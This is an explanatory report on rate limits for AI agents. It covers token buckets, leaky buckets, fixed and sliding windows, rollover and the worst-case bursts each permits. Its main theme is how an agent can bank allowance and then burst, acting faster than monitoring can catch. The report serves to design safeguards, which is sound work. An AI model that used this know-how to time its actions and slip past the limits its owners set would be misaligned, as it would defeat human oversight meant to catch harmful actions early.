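# How rate limits on AI agents can be gamed by banking and bursting

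## What limits on AI agents cap, and what they are for

A rate limit caps how many operations a person or program may carry out in a given period. Web services have long used rate limits to keep one heavy user from crowding out the rest. AI agents now act through software on their own, and their owners use rate limits to keep them from sending a thousand emails or deleting a thousand files before anyone looks. Many of these limits constrain only the average rate, so an agent can stay within them by doing little for a long time and then a great deal at once.

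### Agents, actions and the place of the limiter

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. These tools can read files, run commands and edit code, according to Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*. A chatbot instead gives its output to a person, who decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that generative AI produces text or images for people to use, whereas an agent connects to other software and can act without human intervention.

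An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. In Anthropic's example, a developer tells an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. That small job takes four calls to the model and five to tools.

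Different limiters would count different things in it. The company that hosts the model would count four API calls (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another). The owner of the computer would count five tool calls. The host would also count tokens, the pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word, that companies use to measure and bill model use. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from a large agent platform; the median request carried 70,026 tokens of input, roughly 52,000 words, and produced 188 tokens of output. From here on, "action" means whichever operation a given limiter counts.

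The model only proposes tool calls and separate software carries them out, so a limiter can sit between the agent and its tools. Anthropic's kit lets a developer add a check that blocks a call before it runs. The model then receives a rejection instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An instruction to "go slowly" in the agent's prompt is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow it. In long sessions, the software also condenses older conversation into a summary, which Anthropic warns may lose specific instructions from early on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted planner" whose proposals must pass through controls outside it.

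The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, requires every server that offers tools to "rate limit tool invocations", as did its first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The rule doesn't specify a number or a kind of limit, so a server could comply with a cap that agents almost never reach.

### Five kinds of cap

Caps on agents differ in what they count and in when the allowance comes back.

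- A cap on actions per unit of time sets a speed. OpenAI's *Rate limits* allows customers on the lowest paid tier 5,000 requests a minute to its Astra model.
- A quota per window grants a fixed number of actions for a stretch of time and then starts afresh. The data company Splunk lets administrators set one on agents' tool calls: according to Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting*, the server drops every request over the limit until the next window begins.
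- A lifetime total per task never refills. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks that make agents waste resources, allows each run at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls.
- A cap on simultaneous actions counts only what is still in progress. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lets a customer have between 200,000 and 500,000 requests waiting in its batch queue at one time, depending on the customer's tier. A place comes free when the model has processed a request.
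- A cap on money per period limits the bill. Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, relayed from a Bloomberg report.

Limits on AI agents differ in whether an agent gains anything by waiting. It gains nothing under a lifetime total, since a task that has used 390 of its 400 tool calls has ten left however long it pauses. It also gains nothing under a cap on simultaneous actions, because a slot left empty today does not add a second slot tomorrow. Under a daily quota or a monthly budget, however, the agent can still use whatever it left unused earlier in the period. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, part of a tutorial on controlling agents, recommends different limits for different purposes, with a lifetime total for an agent that should need only ten tool calls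 and a per-second limiter to protect an outside service that can handle only so much traffic.

Operators often apply several caps together, and whichever is reached first limits usage. OpenAI gives the example of a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty very short requests would reach the request limit while using almost none of the token allowance.

Many agents run without such a cap because the owner has to set one. Splunk sets no limits by default. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on a run's cost, tokens and working time, none of which applies until someone sets it. Anthropic's kit likewise lets the loop continue until the model finishes, although the company calls a budget "a good default" for agents in production. A cap written in a configuration file may also have no effect by itself. In Microsoft's tutorial, the developer's own program has to read the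 lifetime cap and enforce it.

### Hard caps and alerts

A hard cap blocks further actions once the agent reaches it, while an alert notifies someone and lets the actions continue. OpenAI offers customers both. A spend alert sends a notification at an amount the customer chooses and lets requests continue, and a hard spend limit makes further requests fail with an error. Google Cloud offers the same choice. According to its *Manage spend cap budgets*, owners receive emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and if they have chosen enforcement, the service also pauses for the rest of the month. When Google Cloud announced this new option, it wrote that cost tools had traditionally alerted managers without enforcing anything, and that many companies had built their own cut-offs, some of which detached the means of payment from the account.

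Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argued in October that paid services should impose a hard cap unless the customer removes it. Agents make it easy to start programs that cost money, and an email sent at midnight does not help an owner who reads it at breakfast, after the program has spent several thousand dollars more. A hard cap can make a working product return errors when the budget runs out. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000, and would give the others a clearly worded checkbox for opting out. He offers no survey to support this, and a shop that loses a day's sales to a cap might well disagree, but he is arguing only about the default, and that shop could opt out. Suppliers have started to introduce caps. Google launched its caps in July 2026, and Amazon's cloud service introduced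 monthly spend limits in September, at first for a limited number of customers.

Spending can also go a little over a hard cap. Google calculates spending with a delay, finishes requests already under way and bills the customer for the excess, so it advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit. Anthropic's kit counts the cost of a model response only after the response arrives, so spending can pass the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. The size of the overshoot depends on how fast the agent spends. With a reporting delay of ten minutes, an agent that spends $1 a minute overshoots by about $10, and one that spends $100 a minute by about $1,000.

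### Three purposes

Operators use limits to share capacity among users, control cost and limit harm, and they often use one limit for all three. OpenAI says its rate limits protect against abuse, help keep access fair and help it manage the total load on its machines. Anthropic's stated reasons are misuse, capacity, unintentional overspending and fair distribution. Microsoft worries about an agent stuck in a loop that calls a search service 10,000 times, which would exhaust a quota, run up a bill and perhaps overload the service.

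For example, two agents might each take 1,440 actions a day, an average of one a minute. The first acts once a minute, around the clock. The second does nothing for 23 hours and 50 minutes, then takes all 1,440 actions in ten minutes, at 144 a minute.

Cost depends almost entirely on the average rate. If each action has a fixed price, the two agents run up the same bill, and a limit on the daily or monthly total controls both equally well, apart from the leakage just described.

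Bursts are less clearly a problem for capacity. A provider with many customers can absorb one customer's ten busy minutes if the others are quiet, and they often are. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Sudden growth can still strain capacity, and OpenAI found per-minute limits insufficient to prevent this. It also refuses requests from customers whose traffic rises too quickly, even when they are within their per-minute limits. Its rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

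An agent's average rate is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Suppose every action is a mistaken email to a customer, and the owner needs ten minutes from the first email to notice and stop the agent. By then the first agent has sent about ten emails and the second has sent all 1,440. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security organisation OWASP, says that rate limits do not prevent an agent from doing something undesirable, but reduce how often it can do so in a given time, which gives monitoring a better chance to catch it early. That reasoning holds only if the limit binds within the time that monitoring takes. A quota of 1,440 a day meets that condition for the first agent only by luck, and does not meet it for the second. *SoK* recommends bounding both short bursts and rolling totals, for actions and for cost. Even then, quotas and rate limits "cap a known counter", in the words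 of *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026). They do not weigh the actions they count, so ten deleted databases use less of a quota than eleven web searches.

### Banking and bursting

The second agent banked its allowance and then burst. Banking means leaving allowance unused, or preparing work in advance, so that the agent can do more later. A burst is a short period of action well above the long-run average. The two forms of banking often go together. For example, the agent could have drafted all 1,440 emails in its quiet hours, so that it only had to send them later.

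Whether any of this breaks a rule depends on how the owner wrote the rule. A quota of 1,440 actions a day permits both agents. A strict limit of one action a minute allows the same daily total but permits only the first agent. Anthropic tells customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, in which case most requests will fail if a customer sends all 60 in the first second.

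A cap's usefulness as a safeguard depends on whether it reduces what an agent can do or only changes when the agent does it. An owner who reads "1,440 a day" as "about one a minute" assumes a per-minute limit that the rule does not set.

Forbidding bursts altogether would slow legitimate work, because useful work is uneven and most bursts are innocent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls by coding agents in the daily work of 43 developers. The median request from a developer led to two tool calls, the mean was 10.8, and the top 1% of requests led to 113 or more. Under a strict limit of one tool call a minute, a request with 113 calls would take nearly two hours, whereas the average request in the study took 4.3 minutes. The sample is small and consists of the researchers' own use, but the far larger platform data have a similar shape, with the busiest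 5% of sessions making 56.1% of all requests. When an agent was working through a chain of tools by itself, the median time between the starts of consecutive model requests was 8.3 seconds. The longer pauses depended on people. Half of the gaps between one user-started task and the next were under a minute and a half, and 1% lasted more than eight hours.

Anthropic's API and Microsoft's tutorial both use a limiter called a token bucket, which allows bursts up to a fixed size. An agent whose user has gone to bed banks allowance without planning to, then bursts when the user returns in the morning. A limiter that uses only timestamps cannot distinguish this agent from one that deliberately waited to burst.

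## How a token bucket works and how large a burst it permits

A token bucket keeps a balance of credits, and each action uses one. The balance grows at a steady refill rate, r, up to a maximum, the capacity b. (Networking texts call the credits "tokens", but this report uses "token" to mean a piece of text.) The refill rate limits the average rate of actions over a long period, and the capacity limits the size of a burst. An owner who sets only the refill rate therefore leaves the burst size to the software's default capacity.

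### The algorithm

When an agent requests an action, the limiter first adds the credits that have accrued since the previous request and discards any above the bucket's capacity. If at least one credit is available, it deducts one and allows the action. Otherwise, it refuses or delays the action.

```
credits = b                       # start with a full bucket
last = now

for each requested action:
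    credits = min(b, credits + r * (now - last))    # refill
    last = now
    if credits >= 1:                                # test
        credits = credits - 1                       # deduct
        allow the action
    else:
        refuse the action, or hold it until credits reach 1
```

The program can calculate the refill when the next request arrives instead of adding a credit every second. A refused request leaves the balance unchanged. In this version the bucket starts full, so a new agent can burst in its first second without having saved any credits. The owner can start the balance at zero to make the agent save up credits before its first burst.

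A limiter can also deduct different amounts for different actions. One that counts tokens of text deducts the size of each request, so its capacity must be at least the size of the largest legitimate request, or that request could never pass. The size is often unclear until the model has finished writing. Anthropic estimates a request's input tokens when the request begins and corrects the estimate during the request, and it counts output tokens as the model produces them. If a limiter makes the deduction afterward and lets the balance fall below zero, the largest deficit it allows works like extra capacity.

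### The most that can pass in a given time

At most b + rt actions can pass in any interval of length t. The bucket starts the interval with at most b credits and gains at most rt more. Each action uses one credit, and the balance cannot go below zero.

The bound applies to every interval, wherever it starts. For a very short interval, rt is close to zero, so the bound is about b. For a very long one, rt is much larger than b. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026) describes b as the most data that can arrive simultaneously and r as the maximum long-term rate.

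The bucket also allows any pattern of actions that stays within b + rt over every interval of length t. If it refuses an action at time t after it was last full, it has discarded no credits since then, so the agent has had b + rt credits to use and has less than one left. The refused action would therefore have taken the agent's total for that interval above b + rt.

Jiang (2026), in *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking*, credits the first study of this bound to the engineer René Cruz, who published it in 1991 in a pair of papers on network delay. Cruz's doctoral thesis, *A Calculus for Network Delay*, explains that earlier work on delay described traffic by probabilities, whereas Cruz assumed only that the data a user sends in any interval stays below an amount that depends on the interval's length. This approach suits AI agents because they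 can choose when to act. A statistical model of past traffic gives little assurance about such a sender, but Cruz's bound holds whatever the sender chooses.

The two agents from the previous section both average one action a minute, or 1,440 a day, but they need very different values of b. With r set to one a minute, the agent that acts once a minute needs a capacity of only 1. The agent that takes all 1,440 actions in ten minutes gains ten credits during the burst, so it needs a capacity of 1,430 and must fill the bucket beforehand. That takes 1,430 minutes, or 23 hours and 50 minutes, which is how long the agent stays quiet. With a capacity of 60, it could take at most 70 actions in those ten minutes.

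The bound holds at the limiter, but a delay further along can make the burst larger. Jiang restates Cruz's result that if traffic within b + rt passes through a system that delays it by up to D, the output stays within (b + rD) + rt. For example, an agent's emails might pass a limiter with a capacity of 60 and a refill rate of one a second, then enter a mail queue that stalls for ten minutes. Up to 660 emails can collect during the stall, and the queue may send them all at once when it recovers. An owner who wants recipients to get no more than 60 at a time has to put the limiter after the queue.

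### How long a burst lasts

Let p be the fastest rate at which an agent can act, and suppose p is greater than r. While the agent acts at full speed, the bucket loses p credits a second and gains r, so a full bucket is empty after b/(p − r) seconds. In that time the agent takes p × b/(p − r) actions.

Suppose r is 1 a second, b is 60 and p is 10 a second. The burst lasts 60/9, or about 6.7 seconds, and contains about 67 actions. (The formula treats credits as a continuous flow. If the agent acts at exactly 0, 0.1, 0.2 seconds and so on, 66 actions pass and the bucket holds too little credit for the next one.) The agent can then continue at one action a second, or stay idle for a minute and burst again. If it keeps repeating the burst and the pause, it takes about 67 actions every 67 seconds, so its average is still one a second.

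With a capacity of 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the first action passes, an attempt a tenth of a second later fails, and from then on one action passes each second. The table gives the maximum number of actions that can pass in intervals of different lengths, counting actions at both ends of each interval.

| Interval | b = 60 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 70 | 11 |
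| 1 minute | 120 | 61 |
| 1 hour | 3,660 | 3,601 |
| 1 day | 86,460 | 86,401 |

The larger bucket permits at most 59 more actions than the smaller one over any period. That raises the maximum for a day by less than 0.1%, but it raises the maximum for ten seconds more than sixfold. An owner who checks a daily usage report could not tell which capacity was in force, but with the larger bucket an agent might send 70 emails in ten seconds, before anyone had read the first.

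The table's first row depends on the agent's speed as well as on the bucket. *Network Calculus Results for TSN* (2025), an introduction to the methods that grew out of Cruz's work, sets the limit at the smaller of b + rt and what the sender can physically send. A faster agent finishes its burst sooner and takes fewer actions during it, because fewer credits arrive in that time. At 100 actions a second, the agent in the example would take about 61 actions in 0.6 seconds, and at two a second it would take 120 in a minute.

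An agent's peak rate p can vary greatly with how it works. Zheng and colleagues found a median gap of 8.3 seconds between model requests. At that pace, an agent that takes one action per request would stay far below a limit of one action a second. But an agent that can run commands could write a short script that sends prepared messages in a loop. The script's speed would depend on the network and the mail server, so it would be unwise to rely on the model's slowness to keep p low. An owner can cap p by adding a second bucket with a capacity of 1 and a faster refill rate, and letting an action through only if both buckets have a credit.

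### Leaky buckets

"Leaky bucket" is the name of two different limiters, and only one of them permits bursts.

The first is a meter in which each action pours a unit of water into a bucket that leaks at rate r, and the limiter refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. The water level equals a token bucket's capacity minus its remaining credits, so with the same r and b, the two limiters allow and refuse exactly the same actions. Chlebus, Cholvi and Kowalski (2018), in *Stability of Adversarial Routing with Feedback*, credit the idea to Jonathan Turner. In 1986 Turner described a counter for each user that goes up when the user sends a packet (a unit of data) and down at a fixed rate. If the counter passes a threshold, the network discards the packet.

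The second is a queue. Actions wait in the bucket and leave through the hole one at a time, at a constant rate, and the limiter discards new arrivals when the queue is full. Suppose an agent submits 60 actions at once and r is one action per second. An empty meter with a capacity of 60 lets them all through immediately, whereas a queue with 60 places releases the last one 59 seconds after the first. The agent builds up no allowance while the queue is empty, so the output never exceeds what a token bucket with a capacity of 1 would allow.

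An owner who reads that a product uses a "leaky bucket" should therefore find out whether it is a meter or a queue. With a capacity of 60, a meter lets 60 emails go out together, while a queue only lets 60 emails wait to be sent.

### Delay and refusal

A limiter that uses a token bucket can delay excess traffic until it conforms, which network engineers call shaping, or refuse it, which they call policing. Some networks instead mark the excess and drop it only if the network becomes busy. Suppose an agent submits 600 actions at once to a full bucket with b = 60 and r = 1 per second. The first 60 pass immediately. Under shaping, the other 540 follow over the next nine minutes, while under policing each returns an error.

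Shaping suits a task in which every action is legitimate and the only worry is speed. But it keeps approved actions in a queue outside the agent. If the owner stops the agent after one minute, about 480 actions are still waiting, and the limiter will keep releasing them unless someone empties the queue. Emptying the queue before it releases them would cancel them, which would be impossible if they had all gone out at the start.

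Policing leaves no such store. When an action is refused, the agent may give up, look for another way to reach its goal, or try again. In the standard token bucket, a refused attempt uses no credit, so an agent that tries ten times a second will get through soon after each new credit arrives. Turner's description does not specify whether refused packets should count, which matters a great deal for an agent that keeps trying. If every attempt raises the counter by one and the counter falls by one a second, ten attempts a second raise it by nine a second. After ten seconds the agent is 90 units further from being able to act, and it must stop for a minute and a half to get back to where it started. Counting refusals therefore penalizes a badly written retry loop severely, which the owner may or may not want.

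### The generic cell rate algorithm

The generic cell rate algorithm can do the same job while storing only one timestamp. Standards bodies specified it for Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a telecommunications technology that sends data in fixed 53-byte cells. The algorithm records when the next action would be due if the sender kept exactly to its permitted average rate, and it allows each action to arrive early by up to a set tolerance.

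```
if now < due - tolerance:
    refuse
else:
    due = max(now, due) + interval
```

The interval, 1/r, is the ideal time between actions. The tolerance is (b − 1)/r, which engineers call the cell delay variation tolerance, while they use "burst tolerance" for b itself. If an agent has been idle for a long time, the "max" restarts the schedule from the present, so idle time beyond the tolerance doesn't allow a larger burst. A token bucket has the same effect because it discards credits above its capacity.

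In the example with r = 1 per second and b = 60, the interval is 1 second and the tolerance is 59 seconds. The first action comes at time 0 and sets the next due time to 1 second. The second comes at 0.1 seconds, which is 0.9 seconds early, and each later action is another 0.9 seconds ahead of schedule. The 66th comes at 6.5 seconds but was due at 65, so it is 58.5 seconds early and passes. The 67th would come at 6.6 seconds, 59.4 seconds early, so the algorithm rejects it.

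In general, the largest burst at peak rate is the tolerance divided by (interval − 1/p), rounded down, plus 1. Here 59/0.9 is 65.6, which rounds down to 65, so the largest burst is 66 actions, the same as the exact count for the token bucket. If the agent could act instantaneously, 1/p would be zero and the largest burst would be 59 + 1 = 60, which is b.

### What the worst timing can do to a queue

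A service processes an agent's actions at its own speed. Queueing theorists have studied how badly a service can perform when the sender stays within the limit of b + rt but sends at the worst possible times. They call this hypothetical sender a leaky-bucket adversary. *A Survey on Adversarial Contention Resolution* (Banicescu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a sender that may add at most b + rt packets in any t consecutive time slots. The main question is whether the system is stable, meaning that the number of waiting packets always stays below some fixed number.

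A token bucket limits both the queue and the wait at a single server. Suppose the server handles R actions a second and R is at least r. At worst, the sender sends b actions at once and then continues at rate r, so the queue never exceeds b, and no action waits longer than b/R seconds if the server takes them in order. If the server handles two actions a second and b is 60, the queue never exceeds 60 actions and the wait never exceeds 30 seconds. Capping the sender's peak rate at ten a second lowers these limits to about 53 actions and 27 seconds. *Network Calculus Results for TSN* finds such limits from a graph of two curves, one for the most actions that can arrive and one for the fewest that the server will have handled. The largest vertical gap between the curves gives the longest queue, and the largest horizontal gap gives the longest wait.

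Networks of servers can behave much worse. In the standard model, each packet follows a route of several links, and each link carries one packet per time step while other packets wait. The adversary chooses both the routes and the timing. In Chlebus and colleagues' version, every link has its own bucket, and a packet needs a credit from each bucket on its route, so the adversary cannot simply overload a link. Queues can still grow forever if the links serve packets in order of arrival.

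Researchers found this instability at lower and lower loads. Echagüe, Cholvi and Fernández (2003), in *Universal Stability Results for Low Rate Adversaries in Packet Switched Networks*, recount that the first proof needed a load of 85% of each link's capacity, and that later proofs lowered this to 83.57%, 74.9% and 50%. *Instability of FIFO at arbitrarily low rates in the adversarial queueing model* (2005) proved that for any load r, however small, some network becomes unstable, although the size of the network used in the proof grows roughly in proportion to 1/r.

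*New Stability Results for Adversarial Queuing* (Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rosén, 2004) proved the 50% result, and the proof shows how this can happen. The network is a chain of small identical parts. A queue of S packets sits in one part, and the adversary times new packets to delay it as it moves to the next. If the load is 50% plus a small amount e, the queue has at least S × (1 + e) packets when it arrives. At a load of 60%, the queue grows to about 2.6 times its original size over ten parts. The adversary then turns the enlarged queue at the end of the chain into a new queue at the beginning, losing only a fraction of it, and repeats the process.

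The adversary in that proof is not allowed to send bursts. In any t steps, it can add at most rt packets, rounded up, that need a given link, which is close to the limit set by a token bucket with a capacity of 1. The damaging bursts form inside the network as packets from different places meet. *Instability of FIFO in Session-Oriented Networks* (2004) showed that first come, first served can fail even if the adversary can't choose a new route for each packet. In that paper, packets travel in fixed sessions, each session obeys its own b + rt limit, and the rates at each server add up to no more than its speed. *Instability of FIFO in the Permanent Sessions Model* (2009) extended the result to arbitrarily small loads.

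Other proofs set conditions under which queues stay bounded. If no packet crosses more than d links, Lotker and colleagues showed that first come, first served is stable at any rate below 1/d, and that any rule that never leaves a link idle while packets wait for it is stable below 1/(d + 1). Echagüe and colleagues slightly improved both figures. Serving the packet that entered the network earliest, rather than the one that reached the link earliest, keeps queues bounded in every network at any load below 100%. *Running in Circles* (2014), a study of networks arranged in a ring, reports that well-placed leaky buckets between the stages can also stabilise any network, because they smooth out bursts that form along the way.

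A different problem arises when senders share one channel and cannot see each other's queues. If two transmit in the same slot, both fail. *Maximum Throughput of Multiple Access Channels in Adversarial Environments* (2018) considers an adversary that supplies one packet per slot on average, which leaves no spare capacity. It proves that with two or more stations and a burstiness of only 2, no algorithm can be both stable and fair (meaning that every packet gets through within a bounded time). The adversary can arrange its packets so that slots keep going empty, and at full load the channel never makes up for an empty slot. Banicescu and colleagues also describe how one large burst can harm other traffic under common retry rules. Failed senders keep retrying at random moments, and their attempts collide with a thin stream of later packets that would have had no trouble without the burst.

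These proofs cover the worst case, and Banicescu and colleagues suggest that the model may be too pessimistic, because it concerns whether queues can grow without limit under a very specific pattern that continues forever. When an agent calls a single service, b limits the queue. Work that passes through several services in one direction is also safe if each service can handle the average load, because the result on delays shows that the burst at every stage is finite. Lotker and colleagues' construction needs a loop, so an owner has more reason to worry when agents hand tasks to one another in circles.

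### The capacity of Anthropic's limiter

According to Anthropic's documentation, its token bucket refills continuously "up to your maximum limit". For a limit of 60 requests a minute, that description is consistent with a refill rate of one request a second. So is the warning that such a limit may be enforced as one request a second, but the two statements suggest different bucket capacities.

If the bucket can hold a full minute's allowance, b is 60. A customer who has been idle for a minute can then send 60 requests at once and up to 60 more over the next minute, for a total of 120, twice the advertised limit. If Anthropic enforces the limit second by second, b is 1, and at most 61 requests can pass in a minute, counting those at both the start and the end.

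Jiang's results explain why the change from a per-minute limit to a bucket is so easy to get wrong. A sender that takes at most 60 actions in any minute also stays within a bucket with b = 60 and r = 1 a second. The reverse is false, and Jiang's conversion from that bucket back to a limit per interval guarantees only 60 actions in any one *second*. To guarantee no more than 60 in every minute, b plus a minute's refill must not exceed 60. A capacity of 10 with a refill of 50 a minute would do it, at the price of a sixth of the average rate. (Quotas that start afresh at fixed times have a loophole of their own.)

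Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute. If the bucket holds a minute's worth of requests, a customer who has been idle could send 4,000 at once and 244,000 over the next hour, including the burst. If it holds a second's worth, the customer could send about 67 at once and 240,067 over the hour. The smaller bucket cuts the burst by a factor of 60 but the hourly total by less than 2%.

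Anthropic could not reduce the capacity of its token limits as far. The same customer may send two million input tokens a minute to Opus 5.5, or about 33,000 a second. The median request in Zheng and colleagues' data has about 70,000 input tokens. If all of them counted towards the limit, a bucket holding one second's allowance could never admit that request.

When a customer exceeds a rate limit, Anthropic polices the traffic by refusing the request, with an error that usually includes the number of seconds to wait. Any earlier retry fails. The customer's software can shape the traffic by holding its next request for that long. Responses also include the number of requests remaining before the limit, so an agent can track how many it has banked.

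The documentation does not give the bucket's capacity, b, but a customer can measure it. The customer leaves the account idle until the bucket refills, then sends small requests at a steady ten a second and counts how many succeed before the first refusal. With a limit of 60 a minute, 66 successes would mean a capacity of about 60, and a refusal on the second request would mean a capacity of 1.

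## Resets, rollover and stored credits

Many limits on AI agents reset each hour, week or month, whereas a token bucket refills continuously. How much an agent can bank under these limits depends on the reset, because some limits cancel unused allowance at that point and others let the agent keep some or all of it.

### Fixed windows and the boundary effect

A fixed-window limit counts actions between set times, such as 12:00 and 12:10, and resets the count to zero when the next window begins. Unused quota expires at the reset, so an agent that was idle for a week gets the same quota as one that was busy all week.

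The agent can still use one quota just before the reset and another just after it. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, which documents a gateway between applications and AI models, gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes. If an application sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11, all 20 succeed. In a faster example from PyrateLimiter, a Python library for rate limiting, six requests can pass within about a tenth of a second under a limit of three a second.

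A quota of N actions per fixed window of length W lets up to 2N actions pass in moments. An interval of length t can touch at most t/W + 1 windows, with t/W rounded up, so the maximum number of actions in that interval is N times that count. A token bucket would need a capacity of 2N and a refill rate of N/W to allow every pattern that the fixed window allows.

This boundary effect grows with the length of the window, even if the average rate stays the same. If the limit averages one action a minute, an agent can take two actions around the reset of a one-minute window, 120 around an hourly reset and 2,880 around a daily one. The bursting agent from the first section, which sends 1,440 emails in ten minutes, could start at 23:50 and send 2,880 by 00:10. The owner's report would show 1,440 emails on each of the two days, which is exactly the daily quota.

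### Sliding windows

A sliding window has no reset. At each request, the limiter counts the actions within a set period, such as the last ten minutes, and refuses the request if the count has reached the quota. In Cloudflare's example, the ten requests at 12:11 would fail because the ten from 12:09 still count. The 12:09 requests stop counting at 12:19, when the agent can send ten more.

A sliding quota halves the largest burst possible under a fixed reset but does not prevent bursts. An agent with a sliding quota of 1,440 emails a day can still send all 1,440 in ten minutes, although it then has to wait almost a day to send more.

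An exact sliding window also needs much more memory than a fixed window, because the limiter has to store the time of each action. A fixed window needs only a count and the time of the next reset. According to PyrateLimiter's documentation, a limit of 1,000 requests a minute stored in the Redis database takes about 89 kilobytes at full use with a sliding window, and about 100 bytes with a token bucket. At the same size per entry, a sliding daily quota with the same average rate would hold 1.44 million entries, or about 128 megabytes, for each agent with its own limit. The documentation warns that daily and monthly quotas can make the record large, and suggests shorter windows or a coarser counter where memory matters more than exactness.

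One such counter keeps totals for only the current and previous fixed windows, and assumes that requests in the previous window were evenly spread. At 12:11, nine-tenths of the window from 12:00 to 12:10 lies within the last ten minutes, so the limiter counts that window's ten requests as nine and allows one more. But if an agent sent all ten at 12:09, the limiter counts them as only two by 12:18 and allows eight more, so 18 requests can pass in nine minutes. The agent can no longer send 20 requests within moments, but it can still send nearly twice the quota within the length of one window.

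### Spending before a reset

If unused allowance expires at the reset, using it just beforehand doesn't reduce what is available later. The user therefore has a reason to use it for tasks that would not have been worth doing earlier.

Before AI agents were common, Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* that each use of a permission by an employee should draw on a limited budget. They had hospitals in mind, where fixed permissions often get in the way of care. They cite a study of Norwegian hospitals in which staff used an emergency override for 17% of all record accesses, too many for anyone to audit. A budget would let a doctor open an unexpected record but prevent anyone from copying the whole database. Salim and colleagues present the budget as an upper bound on the damage an employee can do in any period. If it resets at fixed times, however,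 the boundary effect lets an employee do up to twice that damage by acting on the last night of one period and the first morning of the next.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that the designers of this scheme also asked whether users would spend their whole budget before a round ended to avoid losing it. Employees who used up their budgets quickly were more likely to be audited, which served as a deterrent. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent does not fear an audit, so its budget must be enforced. They also argue that letting an agent make the decisions stops people from spending tactically in this way.

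That seems too optimistic when a person still decides what the agent works on. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, describes trying to use as much as possible of a weekly quota on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Woolf, a data scientist, paid $100 a month, kept a browser window open to watch usage and set phone reminders for each reset. In July 2026 OpenAI also reset everyone's quota six times in about nine days, mostly without warning. A reset that came with half the quota unused felt like a waste of $12, so Woolf began urgently inventing projects to use up the quota before the next one. This is one user's account, but in it the user's wish to avoid wasting quota was enough to cause a burst, without any motive on the agents' part.

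Other users concentrate their work just after a reset. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes scheduling heavy jobs for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, right after the weekly reset, when the allowance is large enough for an agent to work on a project for two hours. If some users empty their quotas before a shared reset time and others start their largest jobs after it, usage can surge even if nobody is trying to get around the limit. A provider can spread out the surge by giving accounts different reset times.

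Parkinson and colleagues propose an agent budget that refills continuously. The earlier budget schemes they compare all refilled once per period, such as a year or a round. Continuous refill removes the deadline and nearly all the pressure to spend credits, but some pressure remains because a full bucket discards new ones. If an agent's bucket is full at 1,440 credits and refills at one credit a minute, the agent loses one credit for each minute it waits. Under a daily quota, it would lose all 1,440 at midnight.

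### Carrying unused allowance over

Rollover reduces the incentive to waste allowance, but it increases the largest possible burst. Economists have studied the same problem in organisations that rush to spend their budgets at year-end. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, models an organisation that gives a budget to someone who knows the real spending needs and might misuse the money. Under the best rules in that model, the budget holder keeps some or all of the unused funds, and in most cases the organisation audits only sufficiently large spending.

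The larger the share of unused actions that carries over, the more an agent can save up by waiting. Suppose an agent gets N actions each day and a share s of its unused actions carries over. If it stays idle, its balance at the start of each day approaches N/(1 − s), which is twice the daily quota when half carries over and ten times when 90% does. With full rollover, the balance grows for as long as the agent waits, unless it is capped, as it is by a token bucket's capacity.

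OpenAI has made banking a feature of Codex. Siddiqui (2026), in *You can now beat ChatGPT Codex rate limits, if you have friends*, reported in June that users could save a reset and apply it when they wanted. Each eligible user got one, and subscribers to two of the plans could earn up to three more by referring friends. According to a message from OpenAI's head of Codex, reproduced on the tracking site Codex Resets, a banked reset replenishes the user's weekly allowance. Someone with all four could therefore use five weeks' allowance in succession. Woolf notes that the resets OpenAI gave out in July expire within 30 days. This limits how many a user can collect, but it brings back the incentive to use them before a deadline.

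### Amazon's CPU credits

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out some virtual machines that store unused processing time. Many customers need a fast machine only occasionally, and these "burstable" machines let them pay for a low baseline speed plus any extra use. AWS's *Key concepts for burstable performance instances* defines one CPU credit as one virtual processor running at full speed for one minute. Two processors running at 25% for two minutes also use one credit.

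The machine earns credits continuously, at a rate that depends on its size, and saves any it doesn't use. The smallest machine in the T3 range earns six credits an hour. If its two processors run at 2%, it uses 2.4 credits an hour and saves 3.6. It can hold up to 144 credits, the amount it earns in 24 hours, and AWS discards anything above that.

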